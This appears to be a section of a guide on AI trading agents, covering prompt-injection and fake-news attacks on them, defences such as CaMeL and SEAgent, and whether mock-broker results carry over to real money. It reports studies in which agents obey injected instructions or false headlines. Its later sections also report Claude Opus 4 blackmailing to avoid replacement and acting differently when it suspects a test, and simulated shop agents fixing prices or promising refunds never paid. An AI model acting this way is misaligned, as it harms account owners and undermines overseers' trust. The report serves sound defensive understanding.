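Injected instructions can be hard to rule out because agents need to follow some of the instructions they read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises a problem report, finds that it depends on a second report, and sensibly reads that one too. A trading agent likewise learns how to write an order from the broker's documentation. The researchers think that whether such an instruction is acceptable depends on its source and how far it changes the task, but today's agents have little reliable information about the source.

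### How often injected instructions work

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents on simulated tasks that include banking. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill that may contain instructions written by an attacker. Developers now publish results from such tests when they release a model.

The security firm Gray Swan runs one such test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5:

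| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These figures give a customer whose broker accepts both Claude and ChatGPT a reason to prefer Claude, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and it doesn't measure trading. OpenAI claims that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a jailbreak is an attempt to persuade a model to break its safety rules, which is a different problem from a stranger putting an instruction in a news story.

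The number of attempts matters because attackers can post repeatedly with little effort. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an agent met one such attack on each of 250 trading days, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 39%. That estimate is probably too high, because a model that resists an attack once tends to resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack got through that older model 4.7% of the time. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would almost always produce at least one success, but Gray Swan measured a 63% success rate within 100 tries.

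The risk also depends on how the agent reaches the account. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

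Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The improvement is still large, and customers who last looked at this problem in 2025 have reason to think better of the best models.

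The possible loss from a successful injection depends on the agent's credential. If the credential bars withdrawals, an attacker can profit only through trades, but an agent that controls a crypto wallet's keys can send the money away, and nobody can reverse the transfer. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model control a wallet's private keys or sign with delegated authority. They also cite an estimate that agents on Virtuals, a crypto platform, paid one another more than $3 million without escrow or any check on delivery. That figure is unaudited and counts payments, not thefts, but it shows that agents already handle substantial sums with few safeguards.

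### What one false headline does

Models resist instructions from strangers better than they resist false news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on the same trading agent, a short program built around OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent received prices, technical indicators and news for one of 15 US stocks and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded its decision on ordinary news, then added one hostile item and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. They also repeated the ordinary case 150 times without a hostile item, and the decision never changed.

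Injected instructions changed the agent's decision in 14% of 3,000 runs, and false information changed it in 62% of 3,750. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because a quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools that the agent did not have. Without those attacks, instructions changed the decision about 16% of the time. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, so neither percentage describes a current Claude or ChatGPT model.

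False reports of a specific event worked best, changing 79% of decisions, compared with 51% for vague claims about the market's mood. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

The agent usually ignored news about a different company, which changed only 7% of its decisions, but it did not check whether a claim about the right company was true. In one test, removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story cut the story's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. A careful reader would also want a source, but would then check whether the arrest had happened.

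Larger models gave only limited protection. On a smaller set of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, 45%. GPT-5 ignored the false report of an arrest for stocks it did not hold, but often reversed its decisions on stocks it had already bought.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the researchers placed the fake item in a block labelled as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. Because real hoaxes aren't labelled, tests that label the fake item can understate how easily an agent is misled.

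The main experiment says little about an agent that already owns the stock, because this agent planned to sell whatever it held. The same two researchers filled that gap in a second study. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three 2026 models a position of 300 shares and an invented report that the company was under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets:

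| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna sells | DeepSeek V4 Flash sells | Gemini 3.5 Flash sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 2013 | 4% at most | 99% | 96% |
| Fake explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 4% at most | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the invented report, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna resisted the 2013 and 2023 hoaxes, and nearly all its replies gave the right reason, that the item needed confirmation. But it sold every time in response to the press release, which in 2000 had cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes.

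Gemini seemed cautious about the 2013 tweet because it remembered the hoax. The original tweet said that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when the tweet named Obama, and in most of its other replies it recognised the hoax. It sold 96% of the time when the researchers changed the name to "the President". A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

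Both studies gave the model one set of facts and asked for an immediate order. A customer's agent can often search the web first, and a model such as Luna that asks for confirmation might search for it and find none. I expect a capable agent with a search tool to sell less often than the models did in these studies. It is hard to say how much less, because a search may also return many copies of the same false story.

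### What a false story costs the owner

A trading decision changed by false information does not always lose money. *Fake News, Real Crashes* replayed two months of prices for six stocks and gave the agent $10,000 plus $10,000 of borrowed money. Repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the news, because it made the agent buy in a market where several of the stocks rose. One stock accounted for most of that gain. Repeated false bad news cost an average of $309.

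The false good news still left the owner worse protected. The account's largest fall from a peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The attacker chose what the agent bought, and prices happened to rise. If they had fallen, the borrowed money would have increased the losses.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that persistently hostile social media posts reduced trading agents' returns, while posts that pointed in random directions did no reliable harm. The test replayed one month of trading in Apple stock to agents built on GPT-4o-mini. A single agent's return for the month fell by 5.2 percentage points when 15% of the posts it read were hostile. The return of a team of three analyst agents and a coordinator fell by only 0.6 points, because two of the analysts read company financial accounts and news instead of social media. At 75% hostile posts,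 the team's return fell by 4.4 points and its advantage over the single agent shrank.

The comparison covers only one stock over one month, but it matters to retail customers because they usually connect a single model that reads everything.

A false story most clearly costs an owner money when other people's agents act on it too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* put the measured decisions into a simulated market for a thinly traded stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes. With no agents in the market, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 400, it fell that far in every run, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of the value of their holdings because the agents sold at prices well below $100.

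The price then recovered within minutes, so an owner who had held the shares would have lost nothing. The attacker could have sold the stock short before posting the story and bought it back from the agents. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the sales arrived over several minutes and the pause compares the price with a recent average.

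The simulation probably makes the agents more alike than real ones, which run on different models with different instructions. Robinhood's 200,000 agentic customers do not all own shares in the same small company. But 200 agents is not many, and an attacker would choose a stock that agents already discuss.

### When prices or holdings are false

Besides news, an agent relies on its data tools and its record of what it owns without checking them. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted these one at a time. They replayed one October's prices for about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index to agents that started with $5,000. Their "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, much as Claude does when a customer connects it to a broker, while their "procedural" agent went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and order.

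The adaptive agent's results were:

| What the researchers changed | Return for the month | Largest share in one stock | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 39% | 2.3% |
| Added genuine news | 11.6% | 80% | 4.7% |
| Added fake news as well | 5.3% | 77% | 4.9% |
| Reversed cues in its instructions | 0.9% | 100% | 8.1% |
| Added false trades to its records | 1.9% | 43% | 3.4% |
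| Reported that it held none of one stock | 9.8% | 63% | 3.1% |

Fake news more than halved the return that the agent had earned with genuine news. The agent had put four-fifths of the account into one company even with genuine news, so owners can face this concentration without an attack.

Reversing the cues in the instructions did the most damage and raised the number of trades from 47 to 391. *TradeTrap* calls this prompt injection, but the researchers edited the agent's own prompt, which a stranger who can only post online could not do. The last row shows why profit is a poor test of whether an agent is working properly. The agent kept buying a stock because its records always showed that it held none, and it made money because the price rose.

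The procedural agent had the opposite problem. Its records always showed shares to sell, so it kept selling shares it didn't own. The simulation allowed short selling, and as prices rose, the account fell from $5,000 to $1,929. At one point it was down 92% from its peak. A broker that bars agents from short selling, as Interactive Brokers does in its separate partition, would have refused the first short sale.

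In another test, a fake MCP server supplied the adaptive agent's prices. It showed Microsoft and Apple down about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server showed a recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent still counted the nine Apple shares among its holdings, and it made no trades.

The last mistake is the most worrying because the agent had made the sale itself a day earlier. It is a single episode, and software could prevent it by fetching the holdings from the broker before every decision. The false prices are harder to guard against. A customer who adds an unofficial market-data server gives the server's operator the chance to supply false prices. Checking each price against the broker's own quote would catch a 60% error.

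*TradeTrap* left out fees and slippage, so the agent that traded 391 times would have done even worse in a real account. The tests covered only one month of prices, so they can't establish how large these effects usually are, but they show how each kind of false information leads to a bad order.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The defences described so far require a model to detect false or hostile information, but others work even if it detects none. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the model turns the owner's request into a program that ordinary software can analyse.

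Suppose the owner writes, "Sell half my Apple shares if the latest quarterly filing reports lower revenue than a year ago." A system of this kind could handle the request as follows:

1. The model reads the owner's sentence, and nothing else, and writes a short program. The program fetches the filing, finds out whether revenue fell, and sells half the shares if it did.
2. Software checks which actions the program can take and what information can affect each one.
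3. A model with no access to the account reads the filing and returns only "yes" or "no".
4. If the answer is "yes", the program sends the order.

An instruction in the filing to buy another stock has no effect, because the program has no step that buys anything. Even if the filing completely fools the model that reads it, the model can only give the wrong answer to one question.

This works only if the agent's tools have clear meanings. It therefore suits an agent that places orders through a broker's MCP server better than one that operates the broker's website, where a click has no clear meaning. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, regardless of what the agent clicked.

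This protection makes the agent less flexible. An owner who writes "find a good trade in today's news" has not said which stock to buy or on what evidence, so no program written in advance can specify the trade. Either the agent chooses the stock based on the news, which again gives the people who wrote it some influence, or it has to stop and ask the owner.

### Tracking where information came from

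A second approach lets the agent choose its steps but restricts what it may do after reading something from an untrusted source. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. Under this method, a central policy decides what each program may do, and the program cannot change it.

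In SEAgent, each tool, database and agent has labels that describe its security properties. SEAgent records how information passes between them as the agent works. Before each action, it checks the path that led there and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. For a brokerage account, a rule might let an agent that has read a stranger's post fetch quotes but require it to ask the user before placing an order.

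SEAgent stopped every attack in the tests, which included AgentDojo, and completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. Strong security usually reduces task completion more than this. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool its own isolated model, completed up to 34% fewer tasks in the same comparison and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools.

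The zero result is impressive but narrow. It covers only attacks from fixed collections, and it depends on the tools themselves being trustworthy, which the false price server in *TradeTrap* was not. It also depends on someone choosing the labels and rules well.

The bigger difficulty is that a trading agent's job includes reading text written by strangers. If the rule requires approval for any order that follows a news story, an agent that trades on news will need approval for nearly every order. The owner then has to review drafts again, with the same problems of tired reviewers. If the owner relaxes the rule so that the agent can trade while they sleep, the agent can act on the false story about the SEC without approval.

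Ji and colleagues define an attack as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. By that definition, selling 300 shares on a false report is not an attack if the user asked the agent to sell on bad news. CaMeL would have the same problem. If a forged filing reports a fall in revenue, the correct answer to the program's question is "yes", and the order goes out as the owner specified.

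### Acting on news that may be false

*Fake News, Real Crashes* explains why a filter that reads each item and blocks the fakes would do badly. A false report of an arrest and a true one can contain the same words, so a filter that uses only the text has to block both or neither. If it blocked every urgent story from an unfamiliar source, the agent would also miss real emergencies.

Checking for a second source gives an agent information from outside the story. In the simulated market, agents that acted only on confirmed news ignored the false headline, and the price barely moved. This result depended partly on the researchers' assumption that no second source would confirm the headline. When they let the check fail for half of 400 agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

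The second source also has to be independent. The four historical hoaxes arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so a program that only checked the sender's name would probably have accepted all of them. The agent could check a claim about revenue against the company's official filing, but a rumour of an arrest has no such record to check, at least in the first few hours.

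*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both checked where a story came from and looked for a second source. Seven had released their code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model.

Splitting the work among several models can help, depending on how they share it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions on eight stocks. When three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which then briefed the trader, the rate fell to 9%. The rate was 74% when three analysts debated with one another first, apparently because the debate turned one false story into a consensus. Splitting the work requires several model calls for every decision, and a customer with a single connected chat app cannot easily set it up.

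In the simulation, waiting for confirmation would have been the better choice even when the news was true. When the company's value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls drove the price 9.6% to 11.1% below its new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 points behind people who had held the stock. The usual objection to waiting is that the price will have moved by then, and speed may be a bigger advantage in real markets than it was in the simulation. But a retail agent that takes minutes to decide is unlikely to react to a headline before professional traders do.

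The remaining protection is to limit how much the agent can do before anyone has confirmed the story. A cap like those tastytrade and Webull already offer reduces the damage from a false story, as it does from any other mistake. A better cap would depend on how well the story has been confirmed. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 account may trade $250 on a single unconfirmed report and $2,000 once the company has confirmed it. If the report is false and the agent sells $250 of stock 10% too cheaply, the owner loses $25, compared with $200 if it had sold the full $2,000. None of the brokers described above offers such a limit, and it needs software that can judge whether a story is confirmed without relying on the model that read it.

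In the simulated market, a limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss reduced the damage. But a stop-loss that sold the shares after a 3% loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales set off the next. A stop-loss becomes dangerous when many owners of a thinly traded stock set the same trigger, which could happen if they all copy the same suggestion. A single owner's stop-loss in a heavily traded stock would not cause such a collapse.

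An owner can also keep strangers' text away from the agent. An agent needs no news to buy $100 of a fund every Monday or to sell a stock after it falls 15%. Such an agent is much better suited to trading unattended, although it still needs accurate prices and an accurate record of its holdings. The owner may give up less than it seems by withholding news. In *TradeTrap*, genuine news raised the agent's return from 7.8% to 11.6% but more than doubled the size of the account's daily swings. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with those swings, fell from 5.7 to 4.3, so relative to the risk it took, the agent did better without the news.

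## Do results from a mock broker carry over to real money?

Suppose an agent spends a month on a mock broker, makes no careless mistakes and ends with a 6% profit. It might not do as well with $5,000 of real money, because real markets react to orders and most simulated ones don't. The agent might also act differently, either because it could tell that the mock account was fake or because real use involves people and situations that the mock didn't include.

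### What a simulated fill leaves out

Alpaca's list of what its paper account ignores starts with market impact, the effect of an order on the price. A quoted price covers only a certain number of shares, so a large buy order uses those up and then takes more expensive ones. Alpaca does not check a paper order against the number of shares on offer, so a paper account can buy almost any amount at the quoted price.

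Suppose an agent sends a market order for 5,000 shares of a small company quoted at $10.00:

| Price | Shares on offer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | $3,000 |
| $10.05 | 700 | $7,035 |
| $10.20 | 1,500 | $15,300 |
| $10.50 | 2,500 | $26,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | $51,585 |

A mock broker that fills every order at the quoted price of $10 charges $50,000 for 5,000 shares. The real order costs $1,585 more, or 3.2%. If the agent later sells all the shares at $10.20, the mock account shows a profit of $1,000 and the real account shows a loss of $585.

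A limit order at $10.05 would have bought 1,000 shares for $10,035 and left the 4,000 more expensive ones unbought. But a mock of this kind would fill the limit order completely too, so the rehearsal gives neither the owner nor the agent a reason to learn how the two order types differ.

Most retail orders are too small for this to matter. An order for 20 of these shares costs $200 both on the mock broker and in the real market. A reply in the Alpaca forum thread *Paper trading order fulfillment delay* says that for reasonable orders in reasonably liquid stocks, the market maker generally fills the whole order at the existing quote. The danger is therefore greatest in thinly traded stocks.

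Queue position affects limit orders that have to wait. Suppose an agent offers to buy 200 shares at $9.99, and orders for 2,000 shares at that price are already waiting. Sellers then accept $9.99 for 1,500 shares, and the price rises. The agent's real order isn't filled, because the earlier orders took all 1,500 shares. Alpaca's paper account ignores the queue, so it can record a purchase as soon as somebody offers shares at $9.99. If the price had kept falling, the agent would have bought the shares in both accounts. With real money, the agent therefore makes the purchases that immediately lose money and misses some that would have gained, which traders call adverse selection.

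Alpaca also leaves out the slippage caused by latency, the delay before an order is executed. This delay can be long for language models. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between a decision and its execution on a crypto exchange's paper account. It averaged 19 seconds for conventional machine-learning methods, 187 seconds for methods that ask a language model directly, and 523 seconds for agents with features such as memory. A mock broker with live quotes at least lets the price move during the delay, whereas a simple backtest executes the agent's trades instantly.

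Alpaca's paper account charges no regulatory fees and, so far, no fees for borrowing shares to sell short. Customers with only a paper account get price data from one exchange, IEX, while the service fills their orders at the best price across the market. The agent may therefore base its decision on a slightly different price from the one at which its order is filled.

Some omissions make the paper account look worse than a real one. It pays no dividends, so a fund that yields 2% falls two percentage points behind its real return each year. It also leaves out price improvement, which means fills at a better price than the quote. For someone who buys funds in small amounts and holds them, paper results may be slightly too low.

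### The same methods on paper and with real money

Yu and colleagues ran four trading methods for the same four weeks in a backtest, on a paper account and with real money. Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, was the only one of its kind among the four. The others were conventional machine-learning methods:

| Method | Backtest | Paper | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
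| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |

Bitcoin rose 11.6% over the same period, so an owner who simply held it would have beaten all four.

Three of the four methods did worse with real money than in paper trading. The gap between the price a method intended and the price it got was nearly six times as large in live trading, although the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. This suggests that the paper account's fills were too favourable.

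Yu and colleagues conclude that paper trading predicts live results better than a backtest does, but the advantage was small for returns. Paper-trading returns differed from live returns by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for backtest returns. For Qwen, the backtest return was closer to the live return.

Part of Qwen's 6.4-point gap may be luck, because a language model can make different choices given the same prices. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran models repeatedly through simulated US stock markets. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average when they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. These runs used a different market and lasted most of a year or longer, so the comparison is rough. Still, an owner whose live account trails the paper account by five points can't assume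 that the broker's fills caused the gap.

If an owner tries five agents on a mock broker and funds the best one, that agent was probably lucky as well as good, and the luck won't last. Yu and colleagues chose their live methods by their paper-trading results up to 23 August. XGBoost gained 27.5% on paper between June and September, but it gained almost nothing in the last four weeks, either on paper or with real money, so real trading did not cause the decline.

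According to a more optimistic reply in another Alpaca forum thread, *Paper Trading market orders fill delay*, paper results generally resemble live ones for a strategy with a reasonable number of orders, and partly filled orders got, on average, about the same price as if they had filled at once. Similar fill prices are plausible for small orders in liquid stocks, but an agent's results also depend on what it decides to buy.

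### Why old prices flatter a strategy

Backtests, which test a trading strategy on past prices, misled people long before anyone connected a language model to a broker. Quantopian was a company that let amateurs write and backtest strategies. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with their performance on later prices. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in its later Sharpe ratio. The more backtests people had run on a strategy, the more its performance dropped afterwards, as one would expect if they had kept adjusting it to fit past prices.

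The crypto test produced a similar reversal. Yu and colleagues moved eight machine-learning methods to paper trading. All eight had made money in a backtest on 2025 prices, but only two made money in paper trading in 2026. The six other methods, most of them based on language models, had all lost money in the backtest but made money in paper trading.

Unlike an ordinary trading program, a language model may remember how the market moved during the period a backtest covers. Suppose a model is tested on trading a stock in March 2020. Its training data covered the crash and the recovery, so it may buy near the bottom for what looks like a good reason, even though the test didn't supply the later prices. Nothing in the log would show that the decision relied on memory.

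Wang measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

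*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that the part of Llama-3.3-70B's forecasting success that was linked to memory disappeared after the model's training cutoff in December 2023. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites work in which models recalled old S&P 500 prices exactly.

A backtest can give an agent news from the future even if the model has memorized nothing about the test period. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so an agent can trade at the 4 p.m. close on a story published at 4:05. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good news and sells it short after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it used each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening price.

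Hiding company names and dates makes it harder for a model to recognise a period, but only prices from after its training cutoff give a clean test. A new model may have just a few months of these. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, has a June 2026 cutoff. Switching to a newer model moves the cutoff later, so the owner loses some of the price history that was safe to test on. Mock trading at live prices avoids the problem because those prices can't have been in the training data.

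### Alpha Arena and other live contests

Nof1, a start-up that sells tools for building trading agents, has run the best-known contests with real money. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, six models each traded crypto with $10,000. They could trade with borrowed money, and they received prices and technical indicators but no news. The software prompted each model for a decision every two or three minutes.

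ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four ended between $4,126 and $5,799, with GPT-5 last. Together the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's figure implies.)

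In a follow-up, eight models traded US technology stocks in four contests over two weeks. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the combined portfolio lost about a third of its capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The winner made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). The other seven models therefore made a profit in just two of their 28 attempts.

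These results are a good reason not to expect easy profits, but they provide little evidence about whether mock results carry over. Nof1 published no matching paper accounts, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from real fills, though much of it probably didn't. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* details one trade in which Claude used 20 times leverage to buy about $67,000 of Bitcoin in an account worth around $10,000. The trade happened to make money, but a mock broker with live prices would have shown the same risk-taking without putting real money at stake.

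Models do better in some forward-looking tests. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents can trade profitably in real time and often outperform buying and holding, though no model or agent design did best across all the assets. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on conventional tests did not reliably trade well on live prices.

Trading contests between models usually produce at least one that makes a profit. If eight models each have an even chance of making a profit, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 99.6%. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

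### A profit carries over less well than a habit

Even a genuine profit on a mock broker may come from the market rather than the agent's choices. An agent that holds technology stocks during a technology boom will make money whether or not it chose well, and it will probably lose some of that money when the boom ends. Finance researchers separate the two effects with a measure called alpha, the part of a return that remains after accounting for the market and for common styles such as buying recent winners.

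None of Wang's 91 runs, which used six models from four companies, produced a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common styles accounted for 78% of the return. The models favored stocks with positive news, but the two that were tested without headlines earned as much. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a similar result from China. Five of ten models beat the market index, and one returned 85% against the index's 37%. After adjusting for exposures, however, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive stock-picking result, of 0.2%.

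An agent's response to instructions carries over better, because it doesn't depend on which way prices move. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of the account in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. An owner can check on a mock broker whether an agent follows a rule like this, and reasonably expect the same behavior with real money.

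Bad habits show up too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers several hundred agents that customers had set up to trade crypto futures, mostly with simulated money. The median position used five times leverage in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. Exchanges liquidate, or forcibly close, a leveraged position when losses use up its deposit. In the calmest markets, 0.7% of positions were liquidated, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile.

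Telling the agents to calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation did not help. Those that stated the figure took positions of the same size as the others and were liquidated more often.

The paper accounts in that study were lenient. They had no slippage or funding payments, which holders of these futures regularly make to one another, and they liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The agents still lost a total of about $217,000 in seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 even without trading fees. Over four days in August, they made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the real exchange.

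If a mock broker fills every order without slippage, a loss is stronger evidence than a profit of how an agent would do with real money. An agent that loses money under those conditions will probably not do better when slippage adds to its costs.

### When the agent can tell that the money is fake

Even if a mock broker's prices were perfect, an agent might behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent using tools, as a trading agent does.

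A model can behave very differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 learned that a company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the model formed the belief itself. But an owner who saw only the runs that the model took for tests would have badly underestimated the risk.

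These models are now old, and newer ones are harder to test. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026. The model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think its preliminary results were much evidence about the model's alignment.

Much less is known about financial tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash was far less likely to sell on a famous hoax when the wording let it recognise the hoax. This shows that recognition can change a trading decision, but not that a model trades differently in a paper account. Yu and colleagues did not vary the information Qwen had about the account, and Barton and colleagues analysed paper and real accounts together. Apollo's insider-trading simulation had no real-money version for comparison.

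A mock broker contains many clues that the agent is being tested. The environment labels on tastytrade's server help prevent accidents, but they also reveal the test. Alpaca's paper service has the word "paper" in its web address. A balance of exactly $100,000, or holdings that vanish overnight, could also reveal the test.

An owner with some technical skill can test whether an agent behaves differently when it is told the account is live. Software between the agent and a mock broker could label the account as paper in half of the runs and as live in the other half, while the saved log keeps the true label. If the agent takes more risks under one label, the owner has found a difference that ordinary rehearsal would have missed. The test costs nothing beyond the model's fees. It is safe only if the computer holds no live credentials, because the agent can no longer rely on the label to notice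 a mistake. An agent that realizes the live label is false will still behave as it does in a test.

An agent might follow the rules more carefully with a mock broker than with real money if it suspects a test, or it might gamble more freely because it thinks nobody can lose anything.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Shopkeeping is a better comparison than trading because the same company has helped run both a simulated business and a real one. In February 2025, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. The model's results varied widely, and every model tested had runs in which it failed to keep track of orders or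 misread delivery dates and never recovered.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment, called Project Vend, lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discount codes to people who asked, and turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

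The model was not the one that had scored best in the simulation, so the comparison isn't exact. But the main source of trouble was that real customers pleaded, joked and bargained with the shopkeeper, which the simulation had left out. It used a formula to calculate customers' purchases, which rose when prices fell.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money but were still easy to talk into things. Two of the agents were ready to sign up to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give its stock away, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

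The simulated scores kept rising. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning $500 into about $8,000 in a longer version of Vending-Bench. In Andon Labs' simulations, it also fixed prices with competitors and promised a refund it never paid. Andon Labs thought the model may have realised it was in a simulation, which makes the misconduct hard to interpret. The model might treat real customers better, but that isn't a safe assumption.

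A trading agent will face less pressure from strangers than an agent running a shop, because it doesn't bargain with customers. Strangers can still influence it through the text it reads. A mock test that uses only a few tidy articles leaves out this influence, much as Vending-Bench left out real customers. Connecting the mock account to live news and social posts restores some of it, although nobody has a financial reason to deceive an agent that can't move a real price.

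### When a test reaches real systems

A mock environment is safe only if it is cut off from the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because somebody had misconfigured the test environments. Anthropic employs people to build such tests, so a customer who configures a mock broker in their spare time is at least as likely to make a mistake.

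The obvious mistake with a mock broker is connecting to the live service instead. Before the first rehearsal, the owner can try the mock credentials at the live address and confirm that the broker refuses them. After the first mock purchase, the owner should also check that nothing new has appeared in the real account. Reading the configuration is not enough, because a different file or an old setting may override it.

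tastytrade's server will send its secrets only to a recognised tastytrade address, and it stops if it finds any other. That protects the credentials from a stranger's server. It is no help against confusing the mock service with the live one if tastytrade recognises both addresses, as it presumably must.

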